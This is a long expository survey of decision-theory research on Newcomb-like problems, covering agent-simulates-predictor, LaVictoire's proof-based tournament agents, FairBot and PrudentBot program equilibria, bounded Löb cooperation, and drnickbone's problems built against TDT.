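An agent that learns from random rounds goes wrong in agent simulates predictor, because a weak predictor can't foresee when those rounds will occur. Whenever the agent randomly takes both boxes, it gets $1,000 more, so it learns to take both every time and loses the million. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes a rival method without random rounds. The agent keeps a finite list of models of its environment, each of which takes a whole strategy as input and returns a payoff. It rejects models that get its past payoffs wrong. From the rest, it picks the model with the highest achievable payoff and follows the strategy that achieves it in that model. In the true model, the strategy determines both the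 prediction and the agent's choice, so the model returns the million for "always take one box".

The list has to be finite because the agent is so optimistic. With infinitely many models, it could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks forever, since there would always be another model in which the shocks stop next time. The method also handles each choice separately, which rules out many ordinary environments, and the agent refuses to pay in Counterfactual Mugging. An earlier paper claimed to prove that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list, but the 2018 post gives a counterexample. The post offers a more restricted claim as a conjecture, which its author suspects is false.

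Neither method covers the case where the agent has been asked to simulate the predictor and report the result. One proposal is to divide the agent's output into parts. The agent would choose the boxes early, while the predictor can still predict that choice, and fill in the report afterwards. It needs a way to decide which divisions to consider and how much computation to spend on each. It may also have to prove in advance that its report will be correct, which is easier if it hands the simulation to a simple subroutine. The proposal does not handle well cases where the agent needs the simulation's result as a key to something else.

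### Thinking longer as a kind of updating

Demski came to see the agent-simulates-predictor problem as a sign of a flaw in UDT itself. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) argues that a long calculation is a kind of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. An agent that refused to update on calculations would have to choose with almost no knowledge of what follows logically from what. Choosing early also works less well against other agents that do the same. A weak predictor lets the agent move first, but two agents of this kind would each try to commit before the other, which Demski describes as a race to make the most uninformed decision.

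Another approach lets the agent learn by meeting the predictor many times. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent successfully as long as the agent runs no programs that need a lot of computation. The agent can then learn that the box is full when it avoids long calculations and takes one box. This approach treats thinking as an act with its own consequences. It is less clear what the agent should do in its last encounter, or if it cares little about later rounds. Someone who thinks the agent has to learn from the rounds themselves can say that it should then take both boxes. The reply is that the agent could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same type, and might discover in time that it does better by deciding early.

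The posts collected under LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* date from 2011 to 2019, and later work mostly concerns the general trade-off. Richard Ngo, commenting on Demski's 2017 post several years after it appeared, proposed another layer, in which an even earlier stage of the market decides how to use the early stage. Martín Soto answered that each layer protects better against learning too much too soon, but leaves the first decision to a stage that knows even less. He thinks nobody can solve the problem in general, because an agent would already have to know which information it wanted to update on. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, applies the same doubt to superintelligent agents. He thinks it unlikely that a fully satisfactory way of being updateless exists, or that such agents would adopt one automatically.

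## How a proof-based agent chooses which procedure it is treated as, 2012 to 2014

A predictor with little computing power will give the million to a one-line program that always takes one box, but nothing to an agent that takes one box for reasons the predictor can't follow. An agent that knows this could work out how the predictor treats the one-line program and then try to get the same treatment. Patrick LaVictoire designed such an agent in the forum series *Decision Theories* (2012), before he and his co-authors wrote the FairBot paper.

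### A tournament of programs

The series is set in a tournament where each programmer submits a program that plays one-off games against the other entries. In a game G, the program X and its opponent Y can read the rules and each other's code, and the payoffs depend only on their two moves. The predictor from Newcomb's problem is another opponent, which receives a payoff for predicting X's choice correctly.

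X has an inference module, a subroutine that tries to prove what a given program will return. No program can determine this for every other program, so a good module sometimes returns "Unknown", but never a wrong answer. If X uses the module to prove statements such as "if I return this, I get that", it can act on a spurious proof, as in the choice between $5 and $10.

LaVictoire considers some quick repairs. X could refuse to prove anything about its own output, but it might still do so through an encoding of its code that it doesn't recognise. It could instead prove only how Y's move depends on its own, and look up the payoffs in a trusted table. But somebody would have to supply the table, and a spurious proof about Y's move could still make X take both boxes.

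His solution is for X to work out what Y would do against some simpler program whose behaviour is easy to prove. That program really does have that behaviour, so X does not have to assume anything false about itself.

### Copying a constant program

The simplest programs always make the same move. For each of its own moves x, let A(x) be the program that always returns x.

```
X(G, Y):
    for each move x:
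        prove what Y does against A(x)
        let u(x) be the payoff that A(x) would get
    return the x with the highest u(x)
```

In Newcomb's problem, X proves that the predictor would fill box B for the program that always takes one box and leave it empty for the program that always takes both. So u(one box) is $1,000,000, u(both) is $1,000, and X takes one box. If the predictor can follow this reasoning, X gets the $1,000,000.

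But X is longer than the constant programs, and a predictor may be able to prove what they do but not what X does. X will still take one box, because it has looked only at how the predictor treats the constant programs. If the predictor finds no proof about X, it leaves the box empty and X gets nothing.

Two more failures occur in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose Y cooperates with the one-line program "always cooperate" and defects against everything else. X finds that u(cooperate) is 2 and u(defect) is 1, so it cooperates. But X is not the one-line program, so Y defects and X gets 0.

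X also defects against a copy of itself. The copy defects against both constant programs because their moves don't depend on its own. X therefore derives that u(cooperate) is 0 and u(defect) is 1. Both copies get 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

### Checking before acting

LaVictoire next adds a "sanity check". Once X has found the best-treated constant program, it tries to prove that Y's actual move against X would give X at least the same payoff. If it succeeds, it makes that program's move. Otherwise it falls back on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. That means defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

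The check stops X from relying on treatment it won't receive. If Y cooperates only with the one-line cooperator, X finds no proof that Y will cooperate with X, so it defects and gets 1 instead of 0. If the predictor is too weak to predict what X will do, X takes both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of nothing. X takes one box only if it can prove that the predictor is strong enough to predict that choice.

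However, the check doesn't help X against its copy. The check can only reject a plan, and X can still imitate only constant programs, none of which gives the copy a reason to cooperate.

### Copying a program that replies

The last version therefore gives X more programs to choose from. Let f be any rule that assigns one of X's moves to each of Y's moves. The program A(f) tries to prove what Y will do against it, then replies with the move f assigns. If X has n possible moves and Y has m, there are n^m such rules. The constant programs are special cases of A(f).

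In the Prisoner's Dilemma there are four. This is how they fare against Y when Y is a copy of X:

| Program that X could imitate | Y's move against it | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | defect | 0 |
| Always defect | defect | 1 |
| Match Y's move | cooperate | 2 |
| Do the opposite of Y's move | defect | 0 |

Y cooperates with the matching program for the same reason it takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The matching program is in effect a predictor, and Y gets 2 by cooperating with it and 1 by defecting. No program on the list does better against Y, so X picks the matching program, checks that Y will treat X as well as it treats that program, and cooperates. LaVictoire notes that this agrees with Yudkowsky's description of a TDT agent, which cooperates exactly when its opponent would take one box with the TDT agent as the predictor.

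He also describes each rule f as a deal that X offers to Y, of the form "if I can prove that you will do this, I will do that". X finds out which deals Y would accept and picks the best one for X. Against a program that always cooperates, the best deal is for X to defect whatever happens, so X defects and gets 3.

X needs to compare only four payoffs here. A more complex program could record how Y treats each of the four simple programs and choose its move based on the whole pattern. There are 16 possible patterns and two possible moves for each, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, ways to write such a program.

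### The gap in the proof

We still need to show that two copies pass each other's checks, which LaVictoire argues as follows. Suppose each has picked the matching program. Let S be the statement that Y cooperates with X, which X tries to prove, and T the statement that X cooperates with Y, which Y tries to prove.

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then X's check succeeds, and X cooperates.
2. So T is true. Y's check succeeds, and Y cooperates.
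3. So S is true. This shows that if S is provable, then S is true, and by Löb's theorem S is provable.

A reader found a gap at step 2. Y has to prove T before it cooperates, even if T is true, and to prove T it has to prove that X will find its own proof. In practice, a program that ever gives up may also stop searching before it reaches a proof, so the existence of a proof doesn't guarantee that the check succeeds.

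Nesov suggested three repairs. An oracle could tell the players whether a proof exists, although they would then no longer be ordinary programs. Someone could work out an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof and make the search long enough to reach it. Or the players could search with no limit, but then they would never finish in many other games. LaVictoire added a warning to his post that the main result was flawed as written, and said he had later found a fix.

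With the oracle, the logical part of the gap closes if one begins with both statements instead of only S. Barasz and colleagues use this method for two FairBots whose code differs. PA can prove from the players' code that if S is provable then T is true, and that if T is provable then S is true. Now suppose that "S and T" is provable. Then S and T are each provable, so both are true. PA can follow this reasoning, which gives

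□(S and T) → (S and T),

and Löb's theorem yields a proof of "S and T". Each player finds the half that it needs.

### Stubborn partners and readable code

Two agents of this kind can still fail to agree if they prefer different deals, even when each would accept a compromise. X checks only the deal it likes best and falls back on the Nash equilibrium if Y rejects that deal.

Readers illustrated the problem using an opponent that cooperates only 99% of the time with partners that always cooperate. The opponent would average 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 2.01, and its partner would average 1.98. The partner does much better than the 1 it would get from mutual defection, but being known to accept such terms gives every opponent a reason to offer them. LaVictoire's agent defects if the opponent would have cooperated fully when that was the only way to get the agent to cooperate. He left the general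 bargaining problem open.

Another reader objected that LaVictoire's agent, X, receives a world already divided into itself, other agents and the rules of the game, while real situations don't come with these labels. Nesov's agent in *Controlling Constant Programs* has to find out which parts of the world depend on its decision. X has a way to avoid spurious proofs, but someone else must first identify those parts for it.

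A game theorist might also find none of this surprising, because submitting code that the opponent can read is a binding commitment, and game theorists have long known that binding commitments solve most dilemmas. One commenter made this objection and thought LaVictoire had oversold his result. The objection is right about the programmers, who are playing a larger game in which they choose code, but it doesn't settle which code they should choose. The solution game theorists already had, cooperating only with an exact copy, works badly when people write their programs independently.

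### What different predictors test

The check shows which kinds of treatment X can obtain. Let p be the program that always takes one box, and consider three predictors.

- One runs the agent and fills box B if the agent takes one box. This is the predictor in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, whose world program calls the agent and looks only at the number it returns.
- Another fills the box if PA proves that the agent returns the same thing as p.
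- The last fills the box if the agent's text is identical to the text of p.

Three agents face them. The first is p itself. The second, X, imitates the best-treated simple program and makes the check. The third, R, takes one box unless PA proves that 0 = 1. An oracle tells R that PA does not prove this, so R always takes one box. But PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that R always takes one box.

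| The predictor tests | p | X | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| output | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| provable behaviour | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| text | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

X gets the million from the predictor that tests provable behaviour, although the proofs this requires seem circular. X finds that this predictor rewards p, but before it can act like p, it has to prove that the predictor will fill the box for X too. The predictor will fill the box only if it can prove that X will take one box.

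Suppose both have an oracle for their searches, and let S be the statement "PA proves that X takes one box". The predictor fills the box exactly when S is true.

1. X's code makes it take one box if PA proves S, and PA can prove this from the code.
2. Suppose that PA does prove S. Then PA can also verify that this proof exists. Together with step 1, this lets PA prove that X takes one box.
3. But "PA proves that X takes one box" is S. So if S is provable, S is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

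X therefore passes its check and takes one box, and the predictor finds the box-filling proof. If the predictor favoured a program that always takes both boxes, X would imitate that one instead and get $1,001,000. Either way, X makes the favoured description true of itself by acting on it. (It cannot always do so for two such predictors at once, as later work showed.)

The result is different with the predictor that compares texts. X finds that p gets the million and checks whether it can prove that it would get the million too. The check fails because PA can prove that X's text differs from p's, so X takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Without the check, it would have taken one box and received nothing. As with Slepnev's agent in a world that reads its text, nothing X returns would change what the predictor finds.

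By Yudkowsky's definition, the problem is unfair when the predictor tests provable behaviour, because R and X make the same choice but get different amounts. X still gets the million, so an agent can sometimes win an unfair problem that rewards a property of its procedure, provided that it acquires the property by deciding in a certain way.

### Programs that reward each other

In a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code, each player is also a predictor that decides what to reward. The paper by Barasz and colleagues compares several ways to make that decision. It grew out of a workshop in April 2013 and earlier forum discussions like LaVictoire's.

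CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each invented it in the 1980s, and Moshe Tennenholtz did so again in 2004. In Tennenholtz's terms, two CliqueBots form a *program equilibrium*, meaning that neither programmer would gain by submitting different code. But as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (2014), Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would defect against each other. A list of acceptable programs would help a little, but the programmers would have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with.

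FairBot cooperates exactly when Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, so it rewards provable behaviour. Two FairBots that search for proofs in different formal systems can also cooperate, even if the systems contradict each other, as long as both systems contain a common core in which the Löb argument works. For example, one might use PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, and the other PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent.

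FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste, since FairBot could have got 3 instead of 2 by defecting. They answer readers who think it kind with a joke about the common cold. A person with a cold would rather stay at home and not infect anyone, whereas going out would help the virus spread. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, with a small chance of starting an outbreak there, but it almost certainly won't. This has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma against a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody thinks they should cooperate in return by infecting their friends.

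PrudentBot avoids the waste by asking one more question:

```
PrudentBot(Y):
    if PA proves that Y cooperates with PrudentBot
       and PA+1 proves that Y defects against DefectBot
    then cooperate
    otherwise defect
```

DefectBot always defects, and PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The second condition excludes opponents that always cooperate. PrudentBot resembles LaVictoire's 2012 agent, which also checks how Y treats an unconditional defector before deciding whether to match Y's move.

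### What the theorems establish

Barasz and colleagues call an agent *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. They prove that FairBot cooperates with its copy. Their other main result is that PrudentBot is unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot. Both FairBot and PrudentBot are unexploitable because PA is sound.

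It is harder to show that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot. PrudentBot first needs a proof in PA+1 that FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so FairBot could find a proof that DefectBot cooperates only if PA were inconsistent. PA+1 includes the axiom that PA is consistent, so it proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot. With that condition met, each agent cooperates if PA proves that the other does, so the argument about "S and T" shows that both cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

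PA cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that FairBot's search will fail. If PrudentBot used only PA for both questions, it could not cooperate even with itself.

These are the payoffs that each agent gets:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | Itself, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call *modal agents*. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts against the agent itself and against certain simpler modal agents. A formula of provability logic can express this dependence, so a computer can calculate how any two modal agents will treat each other, and Barasz and colleagues wrote a program that does so.

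A further theorem shows that modal agents respond only to behaviour. If PA proves that two opponents act alike against everyone, every modal agent treats them alike. CliqueBot can treat such opponents differently, so it isn't a modal agent. The comparison of predictors rests on the same distinction between behaviour and code. An agent can earn cooperation from FairBot or PrudentBot by how it acts, whatever its code looks like.

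PrudentBot could not work without checking how its opponent acts toward a third party. Suppose a modal agent checks only how its opponent acts toward the agent itself. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot does. The agent's check gives the same result for both opponents, so it must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

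### Opponents that spoil every record

No program gets the best possible result against every opponent. For any program X, somebody can write an opponent that checks for X's text and cooperates with everyone except X. The problem remains among modal agents, which don't look at each other's text. If some modal agent can tell two modal agents apart by their behaviour, there is another that cooperates with one and defects against the other.

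TrollBot cooperates with a program only if Peano arithmetic proves that the program cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot sensibly defects against DefectBot, so it gets a payoff of 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot, which always cooperates, gets 2.

JustBot shows that an agent's safety also depends on the kinds of opponents it faces. It cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit it, because it behaves exactly as FairBot does against modal agents. But a program can exploit JustBot if it recognises one particular FairBot by its text, cooperates with that FairBot, and defects against everything else. JustBot will cooperate with this program, which will defect and get 3.

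Barasz and colleagues describe a family of cautious FairBots that look for proofs in the stronger theory PA+K and cooperate only if that theory is consistent. A modal agent that defects against DefectBot has a limited ability to predict its opponents, so if K is large enough, it fails to reach mutual cooperation with these FairBots, even though they would have reciprocated cooperation.

PrudentBot may still be good enough in practice. Some opponents ignore predictions, as CooperateBot does, and others respond to them sensibly, as FairBot does. Barasz and colleagues didn't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they had no formal account of what "naturally" means. They also had no method for games with several good outcomes, where agents like FairBot would have to agree on which to aim for.

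They also answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas, because the exchange of code has to be perfectly reliable and the proofs may take impossibly long to find. In 2012, LaVictoire had suggested that spies gave Cold War governments some of the knowledge of each other that his programs have. But the later paper says that applying its theorems to governments or companies would not be straightforward.

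### Cooperation with limited computation

An agent with an oracle can find any proof that exists. Real programs have to stop searching at some point, and it isn't obvious that the Löb argument still works for them. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies a FairBot that looks only at proofs shorter than k characters. If k is tiny, it finds no proof and defects. If k is very large, two such FairBots cooperate with each other. One might expect them to search until they reach the limit and then defect, because neither has any instruction to make the first move. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first.

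The proof needs a version of Löb's theorem that counts characters. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let f be a computable function that grows fast enough. Suppose that the proof system can prove this for all k:

> If p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The supposition holds for FairBots because their code makes them cooperate if there is a short enough proof of cooperation.

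Critch's main result covers a much wider class of agents. An agent is fair if it cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it. The limit has to increase with the length of the opponent's code, because a longer program takes longer to reason about. Given some conditions on the proof system and on how fast the limits increase, any two fair agents cooperate once their limits are large enough, even if the limits differ and the agents share no code. This is in effect Nesov's second repair with a search long enough to contain the proof. It extends the theorem about cooperation between idealised agents to programs that stop, but the searches are still too long to be practical.

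Critch points out that each agent benefits from its decision before making it, because the other agent reads its code first. A CDT agent would see no reason to cooperate by the time it decides.

Programs can also cooperate by simulating each other, but two programs that each begin by simulating the other will never finish. A variant called the ε-grounded FairBot avoids this by cooperating outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of them meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and all the earlier ones then copy that cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a constant defector gets 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε on average against it, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation as long as ε is below one half. Unlike the proof-based version, it can be exploited, but only with probability ε.

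The two kinds of FairBot also cooperate with each other. Let S be the statement that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate with the proof-based one. If S is provable, the proof-based program finds a proof and cooperates. The ε-grounded program then cooperates too, whether it cooperates outright or copies its opponent, so S is true. By Löb's theorem, S is provable, and both programs cooperate. This pair is also a program equilibrium, even though one program searches for proofs and the other only runs its opponent and flips a weighted coin.

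## Problems built on a simulation of a timeless agent, 2012

LaVictoire's agent can win some of the problems that are unfair by Yudkowsky's definition. *Problematic Problems for TDT* (2012), a post by the LessWrong member drnickbone, describes problems that look fair by that definition but on which a TDT agent earns less than a CDT agent.

For contrast, drnickbone starts with an openly unfair case called Discrimination. This is Yudkowsky's predictor that penalizes followers of a theory Q, with TDT as Q. Box A holds the usual $1,000, and Omega fills box B only if it detects that the player is not running TDT.

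In Problem 1, Omega announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the agent took both. Box A holds $1,000 either way. Omega doesn't examine the player or reveal what the simulated agent chose.

A TDT agent can prove that its choice matches the simulated agent's, so it reasons as in Newcomb's problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Every other agent can follow this reasoning, conclude that box B is full, and take both boxes for $1,001,000. Box A could hold any sum below $1,000,000 without changing the TDT agent's choice, so the others can win almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

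Problem 2 has ten numbered boxes, one of which contains $1,000,000, and the player may take only one box. Omega has simulated a TDT agent on this problem many times and put the prize in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, Omega used the lowest-numbered one.

The prize is in the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, so the agent's chance of winning equals its probability of taking that box. The probabilities for the ten boxes add up to 1, so the smallest cannot be above 0.1. The agent can therefore do no better than 10%, which it achieves by choosing uniformly at random. All ten boxes then tie and the prize goes into box 1. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1.

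| | TDT agent | Agents that work out what TDT does |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Problem 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Problem 2 | 10% chance of $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 for certain |

With a hundred boxes in Problem 2, the TDT agent's chance would fall to 1%, and the others would still win every time.

### Same act, same pay

Problem 1 can be written as a short program:

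```
world():
    if tdt() = "one box" then B := 1,000,000 else B := 0
    if agent() = "one box" then return B
    return B + 1,000
```

The program for Newcomb's problem is the same except that its first line calls `agent()` instead of `tdt()`. Neither program reads the agent's source code. In the version that calls `tdt()`, the call returns "one box", so box B is full for every player. Anyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000, and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. Problem 2 also gives the same amount to players who make the same choice, because the prize is in box 1 for everyone, including a TDT agent that happens to pick that box. In Discrimination, however, two players who both take both boxes can receive sums that differ by a million dollars.

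The TDT agent is still in a special position, because it is the only player for whom the first line runs its own computation. Here is what each agent expects from each choice in Problem 1:

| | Take only B | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| TDT agent | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Any other agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Nobody receives the $1,000 in the top right cell. A TDT agent would get it if its computation had a different output, in which case the simulated agent would have taken both boxes too. Yudkowsky's definition covers only what the mechanism specifies about the player, so it does not capture this difference.

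Problem 1 also conflicts with what Yudkowsky expected of TDT. He meant TDT to agree with Gloria, his agent that picks the decision-type with the highest payoff, on every decision-determined problem that TDT fully understands. Gloria would take both boxes here. But if Omega simulates Gloria instead of a TDT agent, she has to take one box, and other agents can collect the extra $1,000.

### A version for every theory

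A commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* pointed out that Problem 2 can be set up against any theory X. Omega simulates an agent that follows X and puts the prize in the box this agent is least likely to take, so the X agent wins at most 10% of the time. An agent with a different theory and enough computing power can simulate the X agent, find the box and win. Researchers proved a formal version of this result in 2014.

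The construction needs a decision theory that gives a definite answer. When drnickbone tried to work out Problem 2 with a simulated CDT agent, the agent seemed likely to simulate itself forever. Omega might then assign each box zero probability of being chosen and put the prize in box 1. But a real CDT agent could work that out and take box 1, in which case the simulated agent should have taken it too.

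If Omega simulates a CDT agent in Problem 1, that agent takes both boxes, so Omega leaves box B empty and nobody can get more than $1,000. The CDT agent does as well as anyone in this version, but it gets only $1,000, whereas the TDT agent gets $1,000,000 in the version that simulates TDT. A theory can do worse than others in the version that simulates it only if it takes one box, because otherwise Omega leaves box B empty.

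Several readers compared these problems to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. One can extend TDT with a rule that gives the right answer to Problem 1, just as one can add Gödel's unprovable sentence to PA as an axiom. The extended theory has its own version of the problem, as the extended PA has its own unprovable sentence. The problems reminded another reader of the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but we can't infer from this how well Lucas reasons.

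The construction shows that no theory can earn at least as much as every rival on all the problems that Yudkowsky's definition allows. If every theory loses on the problem built against it, that loss cannot count against one theory in particular. Theories may still differ on everything else, so some may still be better than others.

TDT's disadvantage in Problem 2 comes partly from the rule for breaking ties. Nesov described a simpler game in which Omega simulates the actual player and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated player didn't choose. An agent that can flip an unpredictable coin wins half the time, and no other agent can do better. In Problem 2, the TDT agent also randomises, but Omega breaks the resulting tie in a way that everyone can predict. If Omega broke ties at random, all agents would win 10% of the time. One commenter suggested making Omega estimate the probabilities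 from a sample of runs, which would rarely produce an exact tie. Drnickbone replied that Omega could find the probabilities by analysing the code, or treat frequencies as equal if they did not differ significantly after a billion runs.

### Discrimination in disguise

Several readers thought Problem 1 was just a better-hidden form of Discrimination. One said that Omega arranges the boxes so that a TDT agent can't have both prizes, and fills both boxes for everyone else. In fact, Omega puts the same $1,001,000 in the boxes whoever the player is. But the reader was right about what each agent can achieve, because a TDT agent could not have obtained the full amount by deciding differently.

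Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel, uses the same defence when she says that the other player had better options. Drnickbone notes that accusing Omega of rewarding irrationality here repeats the argument that CDT's defenders make about Newcomb's problem.

The two cases differ somewhat. According to TDT, Rachel would have had the million if she had decided differently, because the psychologist was predicting her own decision, whereas a TDT agent that decided differently in Problem 1 would have had only $1,000. A one-boxer can therefore blame Rachel and excuse the TDT agent without contradiction. A two-boxer rejects this reasoning and will think the TDT agent left $1,000 behind for no reason, since the box was full.

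This excuse has a weakness. Yudkowsky argued against CDT on the grounds that CDT agents wish they had a different algorithm, and drnickbone asks whether a TDT agent that expects Problem 1 would want to become a CDT agent. One commenter said no, because the simulated agent would rewrite itself too, so both agents would take both boxes and the player would get only $1,000. That is correct if the simulation includes the moment when the agent can rewrite itself. But if Omega starts the simulation with a TDT agent already in the room, a player who switched earlier is no longer running the computation that Omega simulated. Switching then gains the player up to $1,000 in Problem 1 and up to $900,000 in Problem 2. On this reading, TDT is reflectively inconsistent on problems that appear fair by its own author's definition.

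### What the simulated agent hears

Other readers denied that a TDT agent would take one box. They argued that the simulated agent faces a different problem, since nobody will pay it, so the real agent can take both boxes without implying that the simulated agent did the same.

This would work if Omega had simulated the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The TDT agent would know that the simulated agent had heard a different announcement and taken one box, so it would take both. But Omega says that it simulated *this* problem. The simulated agent hears the same words and can't tell that it won't receive any money, so it applies the same rule to them as the real agent does.

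One reader proposed counting the simulated agent's winnings too, which would put TDT ahead by $2,000,000 to $1,001,000. However, Omega can end the simulation as soon as the agent has chosen, before it receives or spends anything.

A more useful observation in the same discussion is that when Omega makes its announcement, every agent that doesn't run TDT can infer that it is not the simulated agent. A TDT agent cannot infer this, because of the theory it runs rather than any decision it makes. The announcement therefore gives a TDT agent less information than it gives any other agent, which seems to be the best account of how Problem 1 singles out TDT.

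The description can also seem to require an endless chain of simulations, because a truthful Omega must have told the simulated agent that it had already run a simulation. Omega can avoid this by adding "unless you are the simulated agent yourself". It also doesn't need the chain, because it only has to find out what the simulated agent chooses, which doesn't depend on the contents of the simulated boxes.

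To show that the problem is well defined, a commenter sketched it as a program. In the sketch, `tdt()` is a proof-searching agent like Slepnev's, and it receives the source code of a version of the problem in which it is also the player. That version is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, so the search finishes and returns "one box". The actual player can be a single line of code that returns "both". TDT had no formal definition, as some readers complained, but the program works with the formal versions of UDT that already existed.

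### Sneaky strategies

An agent that differs slightly from TDT will still take one box if it can prove that its choice matches the simulated agent's. One commenter imagined TDT-prime, which differs from TDT only in some irrelevant way, and expected it to take both boxes and win because Omega wouldn't recognise it as a duplicate. But Omega doesn't try to recognise duplicates, and if TDT-prime merely converts dollars into yen before it decides, it can still prove that the choices match, so it takes one box. Another commenter imagined an agent that behaves like TDT unless there is a walrus nearby, in which case it tries to train the walrus to fight crime. With no walrus nearby, this agent would probably also make the same choice as the simulated agent.

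A more promising idea uses a difference the agent can detect. Alice and Bob are TDT programs whose code is identical except for a comment containing the program's name. Omega reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice finds that the simulated code matches its own and takes one box. Bob finds Alice's name in the simulated code, concludes that it is not the simulated agent, and takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

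The commenter who proposed the idea thought such agents could still cooperate with a partner whose text differs slightly from their own, unlike CliqueBots, which would defect. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob each see a program that matches their own apart from the name, so they are in the same situation and reach the same decision. In Omega's problem, the simulated Alice is told about a simulation with code identical to hers, while Bob is told about a program with a different name. Bob can treat Alice as the same procedure in both cases and still conclude that in Omega's problem the procedure has received different inputs.

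Much therefore depends on how an agent identifies the parts of the world that its decision controls. *Identity and quining in UDT* (2015), which discusses the "anti-Newcomb problem", attributes UDT's flaw to the use of quining to define the agent's identity.

Drnickbone examined such "sneaky" strategies in a follow-up post. In the basic one, an agent takes both boxes if it can prove that it is not the simulated agent, and otherwise takes one. Omega could make the proof easy by revealing the simulated agent's full code and starting state, but any program that uses the strategy still misses out on the extra $1,000 when Omega simulates exactly that program. If Omega instead says only that it picked a TDT program at random, no TDT agent can prove that Omega picked a different one, so they all take one box and CDT agents again do better than all of them.

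In Problem 2, TDT agents can divide themselves into two groups, for example by a random bit in their code. One group always takes box 1 and the other always takes box 2. If the simulated agent always takes box 1, the other nine boxes tie at probability zero and the prize goes into box 2. If it always takes box 2, the prize goes into box 1. A TDT agent that doesn't know the simulated agent's group then has a 50% chance of winning instead of 10%. A CDT agent doesn't know the group either, so its chance falls from 100% to 50%.

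Omega can defeat this plan as well. If it simulates many TDT agents and combines their choices, boxes 1 and 2 are chosen about equally often, and the prize goes into box 3, which no TDT agent will open. The agents would do better if they went back to choosing uniformly at random.

Readers of the follow-up found a version in which a TDT agent can win about 91% of the time. Omega tells the player the code of the TDT agent it simulated, whereas it told the simulated agent about some other randomly chosen program. Each TDT agent computes an "unlucky number" from 1 to 10 from its own code and always gives the box with that number the lowest probability of being chosen. The prize is therefore in the box with the simulated agent's unlucky number. The player can compute this number and take that box almost every time, unless it is also the player's own unlucky number. That happens one time in ten,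 and the player then chooses almost at random, so its chance of winning is roughly 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. A TDT agent's best result in Problem 2 depends heavily on what Omega reveals and to whom, and none of the strategies works in every version.

### When Omega simulates a mixed population

Omega doesn't have to choose only TDT agents to simulate. Suppose that it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, and doesn't say how the coin landed. As before, it fills box B if the simulated agent takes one box. The simulated CDT agent takes both, so a TDT agent calculates

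T(one box) = 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 0 = $500,000

T(both) = 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $1,000.

It takes one box. A CDT agent takes both and can expect

0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $501,000.

The TDT agent's expected winnings are $500,000. One commenter gave $500,500, but an agent that takes one box never gets the $1,000 in box A. More generally, if Omega simulates a TDT agent with probability s, the TDT agent takes one box whenever s is above 0.001, and the CDT agent then gets $1,000 more on average.

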